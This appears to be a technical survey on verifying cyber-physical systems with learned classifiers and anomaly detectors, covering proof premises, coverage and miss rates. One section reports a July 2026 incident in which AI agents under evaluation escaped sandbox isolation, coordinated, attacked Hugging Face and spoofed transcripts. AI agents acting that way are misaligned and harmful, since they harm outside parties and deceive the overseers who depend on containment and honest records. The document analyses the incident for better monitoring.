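The anomaly detector is meant to catch what the rules leave out. For a program with N machines, each entry in the trace has 2N + 3 numbers: the current state of every machine, the next state of every machine, the time spent in the current state, the time taken by the transition, and the condition that triggered it. A variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network, compresses these numbers to five and then estimates the originals from those five. It was trained only on traces from correct software, so its estimates should be worse for entries unlike those in its training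 data. SAFER calculates how probable the original entry is, given the compressed version, and flags the entry if this probability is below a threshold. The program can then restart from its initial values or return to the last state that passed the check.

Batista de Melo and colleagues tried the detector on four small programs. For each program they ran five experiments, and in each experiment they corrupted one kind of information in half of the test entries. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

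F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Program | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Producer and consumer (one process supplies data to another) | 82.49% |
| Integer overflow (a number grows too large for its storage) | 85.45% |
| Stack overflow (data spill into neighbouring memory) | 90.70% |
| Collision avoidance for a vehicle | 76.65% |
| All four | 83.82% |

On average, the detector flagged about 16% of the normal entries and missed about 18% of the corrupted ones. It did best on corrupted times, where it missed fewer than 5%. It did worst on average on the collision avoidance program, where a miss would matter most. The detector and the recovery method made the programs about two and a half times as large and 4% to 18% slower.

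The F1 scores are less impressive than they look because half of the test entries were corrupted. A detector that flagged every entry would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. SAFER's F1 was also 67% in the worst of the twenty experiments, which corrupted the triggering conditions in the producer-consumer program.

The figures are also based on the best threshold for each program, and engineers still need labelled anomalies to find it. A team with only normal traces could set the threshold to produce a tolerable number of false alarms, but it would not know how many anomalies the detector missed.

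Batista de Melo and colleagues conclude that SAFER can detect up to 83% of the emergent behaviours that runtime verification alone would miss. This main claim goes further than their experiments allow. The 83% is an F1 score, not a detection rate, although the two are close here because a miss rate of 18% gives a detection rate of about 82%. A more serious problem is that the researchers fed the corrupted entries directly to the anomaly detector. Runtime verification might have caught some of them, since a forbidden next state or an overlong execution time would break one of the nine properties. The corruptions also did not arise from interactions between parts of the system. The experiments therefore show that the detector can recognise altered records, but not how well it would recognise emergent behaviour.

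### Rare, common and mixed behaviour

Anomaly detection treats unusual behaviour as a sign of harm, which can lead to both false alarms and missed harm. Suppose a drone swarm meets a rare crosswind and flies a mirror image of its usual formation, but still arrives on time with the drones a safe distance apart. An anomaly detector would probably flag the run, and where real harm is rare, such false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags. A classifier trained on the MOEs has a better chance of accepting the run. Batista de Melo and colleagues would still call the behaviour emergent, and they think such surprises are worth investigating because they reveal a gap in the specification.

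A rush-hour traffic jam is the opposite case, since it is common and harmful. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary weekday traffic would learn to treat jams as normal, but a classifier whose labels come from travel times would flag them. Engineers who want an anomaly detector to catch common harm must first remove the harmful runs from its training data, which requires labelling them.

These two cases are a reason to use both a supervised classifier, which can catch familiar harm, and an anomaly detector, which can catch unfamiliar behaviour. A person would then need to judge whether the unfamiliar behaviour is harmful.

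Neither model helps when a behaviour improves one MOE and worsens another. The swarm paper lists search-area coverage and survivability as example MOEs. A swarm that spreads out may cover more ground but lose more drones. If spreading out raises coverage by 20% and lowers survivability by 30%, the run is positive when coverage counts twice as much as survivability (2 × 20 − 30 = +10) but negative when they count equally (20 − 30 = −10). The classifier learns whichever weighting the labellers used, and its score doesn't show which one that was.

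The swarm paper uses a matrix that weights the MOEs of the whole system by importance and rates how strongly each member's MOEs affect them. This makes the trade-off explicit, but people still have to choose the weights. Engineers could instead train a separate classifier for each MOE and have the engine search for a run that any of them flags. A counterexample would then show which MOE had worsened. But if two MOEs conflict directly, every run might fail one of them.

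### The agent incident of July 2026

Interactions on a much larger scale led to harm in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at the company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

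Under most of the definitions, this case counts as negative emergent behaviour because it arose from interaction, nobody had specified it, and it was plainly incorrect. In Rushby's terms, the designers failed to prevent an interaction, but they were not missing a requirement, since the agents were supposed to stay isolated.

Measures of individual agents would have been a poor guide. An agent's task score does not show whether it worked alone. Even its message count might have looked modest, since 70,000 messages among 1,200 agents over the seven days that Greenblatt covers average about eight per agent per day. A measure of the whole group would have been much clearer. No agents should have been in contact with one another, so the first contact would have been a violation. Connections from the evaluation to outside organisations would also have been useful to measure, because the harm fell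 on a company that had no part in the test.

Neither measure requires a trained classifier, but both require records that the agents cannot alter. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. A classifier that read the spoofed transcripts could have judged a false account of events.

A formal verification engine might not have helped either. If engineers had modelled each agent as isolated, agents would never have exchanged messages in any run of the model, and the engine would have proved that they never communicate.

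## What a verdict means when the property is learned

If the engine finishes its search without a counterexample, it has shown that the model cannot produce any behaviour that the classifier flags. Engineers want a different result, which is that the system cannot produce any harmful behaviour. Three sets make the difference precise:

- R contains the behaviours that the model can reach.
- B contains the behaviours that are truly negative.
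- F contains the behaviours that the classifier flags.

The engine can show that R ∩ F = ∅, meaning that R and F have no behaviour in common, but the engineers want to know that R ∩ B = ∅.

### The two premises

The second statement follows from the first only if the classifier flags every negative behaviour that the model can reach:

R ∩ B ⊆ F

If this premise holds, the classifier would flag any negative behaviour the model could reach, so that behaviour would belong to both R and F. The engine has ruled this out, so the model cannot reach any negative behaviour. The argument fails if the classifier misses even one reachable negative behaviour. That behaviour lies outside F, so the engine's verdict is still correct, but the model can cause harm.

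False alarms do not affect whether the argument is valid. A classifier that flagged everything would satisfy the premise, although no system could then pass the check. Misses outside R do not affect validity either, because the model never produces those behaviours. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia use a similar idea in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) to test a car that brakes when a camera's classifier detects an obstacle. They analyse the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right and with one that is always wrong. This narrows the search to the conditions in which a mistake by the real classifier could affect the car.

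Once the engine has shown that R ∩ F = ∅, the premise can be true only if R ∩ B is empty, which is the conclusion the engineers are trying to reach. To avoid circular reasoning, they need evidence independent of the verdict that the classifier has no misses in some larger set of behaviours that includes R.

The argument so far concerns only the model. A conclusion about the real system needs a second premise, which is that the model contains every behaviour of the real system:

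R_real ⊆ R

This premise was false for the traffic lights with the forgotten night-time mode. Even a perfect classifier cannot help there, because the engine never constructs the run that the classifier would have flagged. Handwritten properties depend on this second premise as much as learned ones.

With both premises in place, and assuming that the engine makes no numerical errors, the full argument is

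R_real ∩ B ⊆ R ∩ B ⊆ R ∩ F = ∅

### Counterexamples can be checked, but misses stay hidden

When the property is learned, a counterexample and a proof deserve different amounts of trust. Engineers can replay a counterexample in a simulator, calculate the measures of effectiveness (MOEs) or ask a pilot to sit through it. They may find that the behaviour is harmful, that the classifier raised a false alarm, or that the real system could not behave in this way. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) note that when a specification contains a neural network, a formal guarantee is only as good as that network. But when verification fails, people can examine the counterexample to determine whether the fault lies in the system under test or in the specification's network. If the network is at fault, the counterexample may show where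 it needs more training data.

A proof includes no run to inspect, so if the classifier has missed a harmful behaviour, nothing in the engine's output distinguishes that behaviour from the other unflagged ones. Verification therefore tends to expose false alarms but may leave a miss hidden until the system causes harm.

The proof still shows that the model cannot produce any behaviour that the classifier would flag, even in combinations of conditions that nobody has simulated. Engineers could report exactly that, together with the evidence on how often the classifier misses harm.

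### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy describes a finite sample, whereas the first premise concerns every reachable negative behaviour. Even very high accuracy therefore does not establish the premise.

Suppose a model has 10,000 reachable behaviours, of which 100 are negative. The classifier flags 98 of the negative behaviours and misses two. It also flags 50 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. It makes 52 errors, so its accuracy is 99.48%.

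The engineers run the engine, examine the counterexample, repair the system, and repeat until the engine finds no flagged behaviour. We assume that the repairs remove all the flagged behaviours and change nothing else.

| | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable behaviours | 10,000 | 9,852 |
| Truly negative behaviours | 100 | 2 |
| Flagged behaviours | 148 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.48% | 99.98% |
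| Recall for negative behaviours | 98% | 0% |

The two negative behaviours that remain are the two that the classifier missed. The repairs removed every harmful behaviour it could recognise, so its recall has fallen from 98% to zero, even though the classifier itself is unchanged and its accuracy has risen. An engineer who presents the proof with the original 98% recall is using a figure that does not apply to the repaired system.

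The repairs have still made the system much safer. If all behaviours are equally likely, harm used to occur in one run in 100 and now occurs in one run in 4,926. But reporting that harm can no longer occur would be a mistake. Relying on the lower rate would also be risky without knowing how likely the two missed behaviours are, since either could be common in service.

Finding them by inspection would take a lot of work. If people reviewed 1,000 of the 9,852 remaining behaviours at random, they would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. They would need to review about 2,900 for a 50% chance.

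Real repairs have less predictable effects than the one in this example. A new controller gain might remove the cause of all 100 negative behaviours, including the two misses. But a repair can also turn a flagged behaviour into a miss. Under the rule in the pitch study, a change that raises a run's score from 0.25 to 0.35 removes the violation, even if the flight is as uncomfortable as before. This is especially a risk when engineers or an automatic design tool adjust the system specifically to raise the classifier's score.

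Even a perfect test result would not show that a classifier catches every negative behaviour. Suppose it flags all of 300 independent harmful test runs. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would have about a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 reachable negative behaviours.

A low average miss rate can also hide many misses in one type of harm. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied classifiers that check each action a robot proposes and apply the brakes if the action looks dangerous. In their simulation, a ball moved through a maze in which a block could appear. They set each classifier's threshold so that it should accept only about 2% of hazardous actions. One classifier accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, but 15.3% of those in which the block caused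 the danger. The camera images showed the block, but the compressed description given to the classifier omitted it. A classifier could miss an unfamiliar form of emergent harm in the same way, even if its overall figures were excellent.

### Why exhaustive search turns up the classifier's errors

An exhaustive search looks for any behaviour that meets the condition, including unusual ones that nobody collected for a test set, so the classifier's rare mistakes can make up a large part of what the search finds. In the example of 10,000 behaviours, the classifier raises false alarms on only 0.5% of the acceptable ones, but these make up 50 of the 148 behaviours that the engine could return, or about a third. Once the engineers have repaired the 98 correctly flagged behaviours, every further counterexample is a false alarm.

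Neural networks make the problem worse because they accept far more inputs than any training set can contain. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels can take 256^(1,000 × 600 × 3) different values. Training makes a network's output match the labels on a tiny fraction of these. For inputs far from the training examples, the output may have little to do with what the labels mean.

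Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, saw this happen with networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used the verification engine Marabou to search for images that a network assigned to a given digit without enough confidence. The search allowed any image, and the counterexamples were often random noise. The researchers could not identify any that looked close to the original data.

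The engine has less freedom in the aircraft pitch study, where it chooses only the starting state. It cannot feed the classifier arbitrary noise, because the aircraft model would not produce it. But it can still choose starting states that were rare or absent in the training data, where the classifier's score is least reliable.

The engine never returns a miss, meaning a harmful run that scores above the threshold, as a counterexample. Engineers could look for some misses by having the engine search for runs that score just above the threshold and judging those runs themselves, but this would not find a harmful run that scores well above it, at 0.95 for example.

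### Neuro-symbolic specifications

Xie and colleagues developed a general formal language for properties that contain neural networks. They believed theirs was the first neuro-symbolic approach to formal verification, meaning one that combines neural networks with logic. Three years earlier, Raman and Jeppu had used a trained classifier as the property for a verification engine, but only for one case and without a general language.

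Their main example is a network f that steers a car from camera images. The car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Writing this rule in terms of pixels would require a description of every possible stop sign, at every angle and position. Xie and colleagues point out that if anyone could write such a description, nobody would need machine learning to detect the signs. They instead train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and call it a specification network. The rule then becomes

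{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first bracket contains the condition on the inputs, in this case that both networks receive the same image. The middle part represents running the two networks, and the last bracket contains the condition their outputs must satisfy.

To check the rule, a program translates both networks into equations. Each artificial neuron becomes a variable whose value depends on the neurons in the layer before it. For a common type of neuron, the equation is

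X = max(0, w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where the w's are the strengths of the connections. The program joins the equations of f and g and adds the statement that the rule is broken. A solver then looks for values that satisfy everything at once. If it finds them, they describe an image that violates the rule. If no such values exist, the rule holds for every possible image.

The solver treats the two networks alike, so the proof relates f to g and not to real stop signs. When g fails to recognise a sign, the rule does not constrain the car's behaviour for that image. If g classified every image as having no stop sign, any steering network would satisfy the rule. A missed detection in the pitch study has the same effect.

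Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply specification networks. In the pitch study, the classifier and the neural controller used the same inputs, so neither had information such as the aircraft's mass.

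The researchers built a prototype on Marabou and tested it with small networks that classified images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The networks had one or three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each, and the images measured between 14 × 14 and 28 × 28 pixels. There were 2,200 verification tasks, based on three kinds of property:

- If the specification network assigns an image to a class, the tested network does too.
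- If an image resembles the training data, the tested network classifies it with high confidence.
- The two networks give nearly the same outputs for every image.

For the digits, the prototype ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples in all the others. For the traffic signs, it proved the first property for every network and found counterexamples to the other two. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, and they think the low resolution of the traffic sign images explains the successful proofs. The experiments show that existing engines can handle a property of this kind, but not that the specification networks describe the intended property well.

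For the second property, the specification network was an autoencoder, the kind of network SAFER uses to detect anomalies. The property ignored any image that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, so the counterexamples looked much more like real digits than the random noise had.

The same filter could be dangerous in a search for emergent harm. Unforeseen harm may well look unlike the training data, so a filter on whole runs could remove the runs that matter most. Engineers could instead filter only the starting conditions and disturbances, to exclude situations that cannot occur in service. The engine would still check any behaviour that follows from realistic conditions, however strange.

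### Later work on learned specifications

Wu and colleagues use a learned network to describe the inputs for which a property must hold. Their specifications cover changes such as fog or brightness, which are hard to express in equations. A generative network, G, produces altered versions of an image x, and a list of numbers, z, controls the alteration. In simplified form, the property is

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, the classifier gives G(x, z) the same label as x

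A successful proof covers every altered image that G can produce within the limit δ, but it covers real fog only as far as G imitates fog well. Here too, part of the intended property goes unchecked if the learned network can't produce some effects of real fog.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) criticises Xie and colleagues' approach on practical grounds. It describes their logic as limited in what it can express and notes that the logic has no formal treatment of probability. It also reports that solver-based verification methods cannot scale to large networks with many inputs. The 2022 experiments used small networks, which is consistent with the criticism about scale.

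Such properties were also awkward to state in standard tools, because the usual file formats could refer to only one network at a time (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). A check of the neural pitch controller needs at least two networks, the controller and the classifier, and it applies the controller again at every frame. Engineers could merge everything into one network before verification, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the merged network is not the set of networks that runs in the deployed system. Merging also prevents the solver from reusing results about one copy of a network for the other copies.

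VNN-LIB is a standard language for writing queries for neural network verifiers, and version 2.0 allows one query to include several networks or several uses of the same network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), every regular-track benchmark had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and the tools could handle most of them. This makes learned properties easier to state and to exchange between tools, but the first premise still needs separate evidence.

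The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes explicit rules for the interface between neural and logical components, so that later stages do not treat uncertain predictions as certain. The threshold in the pitch study hides that uncertainty, because scores of 0.31 and 0.99 both satisfy the property and the difference does not appear in the engine's final verdict.

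### Objections and replies

Handwritten properties are fallible too. If V is the set of behaviours that violate a handwritten property, the engineers need R ∩ B ⊆ V, which has the same form as the premise for a classifier. For example, traffic lights that stay red forever satisfy the rule that two lights are never both green, although no driver would ever cross. A system can satisfy its property and still show bad behaviour whether a person writes the property, a program infers it from recorded runs or a classifier supplies it.

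However, people can find mistakes in a handwritten property by reading it, which they cannot do with a neural network. An engineer who reads the traffic light rule may notice that it allows permanent red and add a second rule that each light must eventually turn green. The correction then applies to every run. Engineers mostly have to judge a network from examples, and retraining it on one miss may not correct similar misses. The advantage of a handwritten rule shrinks as the rule gets longer and harder to understand.

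Another objection is that, without a learned property, there would often be no formal property to verify. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, explain that formal techniques need mathematically stated requirements, and that the perception systems of self-driving vehicles are hard to specify this way. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. People can easily see when the sweets have spilled but would struggle to write a formula for it.

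Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier to recognise failures such as spills. They also train a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. A reachability analysis then estimates from which states the robot can no longer avoid a failure, whatever it does. In theory, the estimate satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z is the world model's description of the present situation, ℓ(z) is the classifier's score, and z′ is the predicted situation after action a. A negative ℓ(z) means that a failure has already happened, while V(z) is also negative when even the best actions will lead to a failure. The robot's controller can use V to intervene before the sweets spill. The method reduced failures by 63.6% compared with a robot trained only to imitate demonstrations.

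This is good evidence that a learned description of failure can be useful where nobody has a formula, but it isn't a proof of safety. In the design by Nakamura and colleagues, the model of the system and the classifier that identifies failures are both learned. They say that even a perfect solution to their equations would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the two. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, warn that errors in the world model can carry over into the estimate of safety. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that such estimates can be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations, so that the robot fails to prevent even known types of failure.

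When a property has no written formula, it therefore makes sense to use a learned one to search for faults, since people can check each counterexample. But the lack of a formula doesn't make a proof based on the learned property any more reliable. Some other designs avoid this problem by using learning only to suggest answers, which an exact method then checks.

### The price of a cautious threshold

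Engineers can also reduce misses by setting a more cautious threshold, and Mootz and colleagues measured how many more false alarms this caused in their robot classifiers. They used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known hazards not used in training. A high score means danger, and the classifier refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. With 598 known hazards and a permitted miss rate of 2%, they set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, because 0.02 × (598 + 1) is 11.98 and the method rounds down.

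Researchers compared a classifier that used the planner's compressed description of the scene with one that used a separate description learned from safety labels.

| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's description | Safe actions refused, separate safety description |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

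A robot can tolerate many false alarms, because each one only makes it brake. With the separate safety description and a permitted miss rate of 2%, the robot reached its goal in 72% of the attempts where this was possible, the same share as without a classifier. In formal verification, however, if the classifier flags even one acceptable behaviour that the model can reach, the engine returns a counterexample instead of a proof. The engineers must then retrain the classifier, lower its sensitivity or prevent the system from doing something harmless.

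No threshold can separate two situations that give the classifier the same input. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The classifier that used the planner's description separated none of the pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The classifier with the separate safety description separated 86% of the pairs. When a classifier misses hazards because it lacks information, better measurements will help far more than a stricter threshold.

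Conformal calibration also cannot reduce the permitted miss rate to zero. A rate of δ needs at least 1/δ − 1 known hazards, so a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. The guarantee assumes that new hazards arise in the same way as those used for calibration. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their classifiers on random actions and left planner-proposed actions to future work. The runs that a verification engine constructs are not random samples either, so a 2% miss rate on recorded hazards may not apply to them.

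## Coverage of behaviours by the training data and by the search

A verification engine can construct runs that nobody has ever simulated, and the classifier has to score every one of them. How far engineers can trust those scores depends on coverage, the share of possible behaviours that the data or the search has reached. The pairing needs three kinds of coverage:

- The training runs have to cover the operating conditions, such as the aircraft's speed and mass and the density of the air.
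- The labelled examples have to cover the ways in which the system can do harm.
- The engine's search has to cover the states of the model, which depends on the starting states, the disturbances and the length of run that it allows.

Good coverage of one kind does not make up for a gap in another. If no training run involves a heavy aircraft flying slowly, the classifier's scores for that condition are guesses, even if the engine searches it exhaustively. Even if the runs cover every condition, an aircraft that settles smoothly at the wrong angle may get a high score if every negative example is a growing oscillation. And if the engine's model has no gusts, the search leaves out every oscillation that a gust would set off.

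### The nine runs of the pitch study

In their pitch study, Raman and Jeppu set speed, mass and air density each to 80%, 100% or 120% of its normal value. Testing every combination takes 27 runs (3 × 3 × 3). They instead used a nine-run orthogonal array, a test plan in which every pair of levels occurs together equally often. The last column below gives a rough measure of the force the air can exert on the aircraft relative to its mass (density × speed² ÷ mass, scaled to equal 1 under normal conditions).

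| Run | Speed | Mass | Density | Force for its mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| E2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| E3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| E4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| E5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| E6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.50 |
| E7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| E8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| E9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.80 |

The aircraft is slow and heavy in E1, slow and in thin air in E3, and heavy and in thin air in E7, but no run combines all three conditions. Together they give a force measure of 0.8 × 0.8² ÷ 1.2 = 0.43, a third below the lowest value in the nine runs, so the controller has unusually little force to move the nose. If an oscillation occurs only under these conditions, data from the nine runs cannot contain it.

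*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines a measure for such gaps, the proportion of valid combinations of t values that a set of tests includes. The pitch plan covers all 27 pairs of levels but only 9 of the 27 triples (33%), and it doesn't test values between the levels.

Experience with ordinary software gives some support to testing in pairs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single parameter caused many of the faults studied, interactions between two caused a smaller proportion, and combinations of three to six caused progressively fewer. This is less reassuring for emergent behaviour, where the faults of interest arise from interactions. Running all 27 combinations would also have taken only nine minutes of simulated flight, at 20 seconds each. The saving becomes essential in larger systems, since twenty factors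 at three levels each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

Raman and Jeppu also ran about 1,000 random cases to draw their stable zone, and some of those may have come close to the missing triples. They do not report which runs supplied the classifier's 5 million records, so its coverage of the triples is unknown. The number of records is not a measure of coverage, since they may come from only about 2,500 flights of 20 seconds, and recording at ten times the frame rate would have produced ten times as many records from the same flights. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* recommends measuring combinations because this can reveal where even large volumes of data are inadequate.

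The study covered an even narrower range of negative behaviours. They came only from an aircraft outside its design limits and from the half-trained neural controller, and in both cases the controller was badly matched to the aircraft. A flight could be equally rough for passengers if sensor readings arrive late, the elevator reaches the end of its travel, or the pilot and the controller correct the same error at once. The study describes no examples of these, and the classifier might not flag the resulting motion if it looks too different from the bad behaviour in the study.

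The engine's search held the set point constant and covered only 2 seconds of flight, so it excluded a second change of set point during the manoeuvre and most of any slow motion. One such motion is the phugoid, a natural oscillation in which an aircraft speeds up as it descends and slows down as it climbs, over tens of seconds. It feels much like the roller coaster in the study's comfort scale, but a 2-second search would include only a small part of one swing, even if the model reproduced the motion. Unless the engine can also vary the speed, mass and density, a completed search covers only the one combination of those values in the model.

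### How many runs a low miss rate requires

Engineers can estimate the classifier's miss rate by testing it on negative runs that it has not seen. If it misses a share p of such runs, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of flagging all of n independent ones. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

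The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for k failures in n trials. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

To show that a classifier misses no more than 1 negative run in 10,000, engineers need to test it on about 30,000 negative runs without a miss. If 1 run in 1,000 is negative, they have to simulate about 30 million runs to collect that many. At 20 seconds per run, this is about 19 years of simulated flight.

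Counting records instead of runs makes the result look far better than it is. If half of the pitch study's roughly 2,500 runs were negative and the classifier flagged them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 3/1,250, or about 1 in 400. Treating the 2.5 million negative records as independent would give a limit of about 1 in 800,000.

The formula also assumes that each kind of negative run is as common in the test as it will be in service. Even then, the limit applies to an average over all negative runs. If one kind of harm makes up one negative run in 100,000, the classifier could miss it every time and still pass the 30,000-run test.

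### Searching for pairs on either side of the boundary

Because harmful runs are slow to collect at random, Litton, Drusinsky and Michael search for them. They call their classifiers machine-learned correctness properties, which are machine learning models that determine whether a system's behaviour meets a requirement. They see three advantages over properties written in logic: engineers can produce them without expert knowledge of formal notation, the trained model is already executable, and any behaviour the system can show in its environment can serve as training data. Litton (2024) develops the idea in a dissertation, *Lightweight Verification and Validation of Cyberphysical Systems Using Machine-Learned Correctness Properties*.

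Litton and colleagues took their test case from public records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when the car or its backup driver switches off the automatic control. In September 2019 Zoox reported one in which the car had misjudged whether a vehicle cutting into its lane would yield. They recreated this kind of encounter in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three vehicles: the self-driving car, an "adversary" that changes lanes beside it, and another vehicle that encroaches on the adversary's lane and forces it towards the car.

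The search produces pairs of nearly identical adversary paths, only one of which ends in a collision. Requiring such pairs rules out "suicide" manoeuvres, in which the adversary rams a car that can do little to avoid it. These crashes are easy to generate but don't show how well the car makes decisions.

To find the pairs, they adapted the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events:

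1. Draw a batch of candidate paths from a probability distribution. Each path is a sequence of positions on a grid and of accelerations.
2. Run the paths in the simulator and score them.
3. Keep the best-scoring share, called the elite set.
4. Shift the distribution towards the elite set, and repeat until the scores meet the required conditions.

The name refers to a measure of the distance between two distributions. Each update brings the sampling distribution closer to an ideal one that would generate only the wanted events. In this case the score is

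S = 3C + 2G + 2D + V + R

and lower is better. C favours short paths, G keeps speeds positive, and D favours pairs whose two paths are similar. V favours paths that lie about two standard deviations from the average of those already found, so that the collection becomes more varied. R is zero when a path meets the fixed requirements, such as colliding or not colliding, and otherwise so large that it outweighs everything else.

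Pairs narrow the range in which the boundary can lie. In an invented example, a collision follows whenever the adversary cuts in less than 8 metres ahead. Random tests might yield one collision at 3 metres and safe runs at 15 metres or more. Any boundary between 3 and 15 metres fits these data, and a classifier that puts it at 5 metres will miss every collision between 5 and 8. A pair of runs at 7.8 and 8.2 metres narrows the range to 40 centimetres. But real paths differ in many quantities at once, so each pair locates the boundary in only one place. Without V, the search could keep returning nearly the same pair.

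Litton and colleagues added examples further from the boundary. "Variant" paths come from the same distributions as the pairs but differ more from them. "Rudimentary" paths are routine lane changes, drawn from the distributions before the search altered them. The full data set had 770 paths without a collision and 210 with one. In the main experiment, the classifiers received readings every 0.2 seconds, from three seconds to one second before the potential collision.

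The researchers compared three kinds of classifier. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which votes on the label. A support vector machine separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.25 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.32 s |
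| LSTM | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 46.5 s |

The forest performed best and trained in a quarter of a second on a laptop. When the readings ended earlier, up to five seconds before the potential collision, F1 fell on average, but the forest and the LSTM still predicted many outcomes correctly.

In two further experiments, the researchers trained a forest on the close pairs alone and tested it on the paths they had left out. It misclassified one of 520 routine lane changes, which suggests that examples near the boundary can be enough to get the easy cases right. On the variant paths, F1 stayed at 0.97, but the miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, even though the variants came from the same simulator, manoeuvre and distributions as the pairs. A collision that arises in some other way could differ from the training data much more.

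These results are encouraging for a proof of concept, but the data set is too small to support a very low miss rate. Litton and colleagues do not state the size of their main test set. Even if it contained all 210 collision paths and the forest flagged every one, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.4% by the 3/n rule. The search selected the paths in the data set, so they are also not independent draws from ordinary traffic.

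The classifiers received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, without the noise of real sensors. The researchers counted the readings back from a known collision time, but a car on the road would need some other signal to start the count, such as the approach of a nearby vehicle. They also suggest that the data need more variety in weather, road friction, lighting and types of junction. A better search along the collision boundary would not fill these gaps in the coverage of operating conditions while the simulated conditions stay the same.

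### Other searches for rare failures

In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei searched for failures that need a combination of causes. They tested a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by advising them to change speed. Each simulated episode sent 30 aircraft along two crossing routes. A second learning program trained a few of these aircraft, the adversaries, to cause conflicts, and the researchers counted the aircraft that came into conflict with another.

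Two trained adversaries caused an average of 3.89 aircraft per episode to come into conflict, compared with 2.12 for two adversaries that chose their actions at random. Part of the increase came from conflicts between two aircraft that were both following the system's advice, which rose from 0.21 to 0.34. The adversaries had led these aircraft to endanger each other, a harm that measurements of a single aircraft would not explain. With five adversaries, the trained ones had almost no advantage (5.30 against 5.20), perhaps because random behaviour was disruptive enough.

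Guo and colleagues then removed the adversaries and searched for bad settings of the aircraft's speed limits. When they varied only the minimum speed, the worst setting they found gave 1.60 aircraft in conflict per episode. When they varied the minimum and maximum together, the worst gave 5.40, while random choice of both reached at most 2.60. In this system, at least, testing one factor at a time would have missed much worse settings. When the researchers combined adversaries with changes to the minimum speed, their search found 7.00 aircraft in conflict, against 4.80 for random choice. But a directed search can also miss bad settings, because this one repeatedly got stuck in local optima, settings that were worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall.

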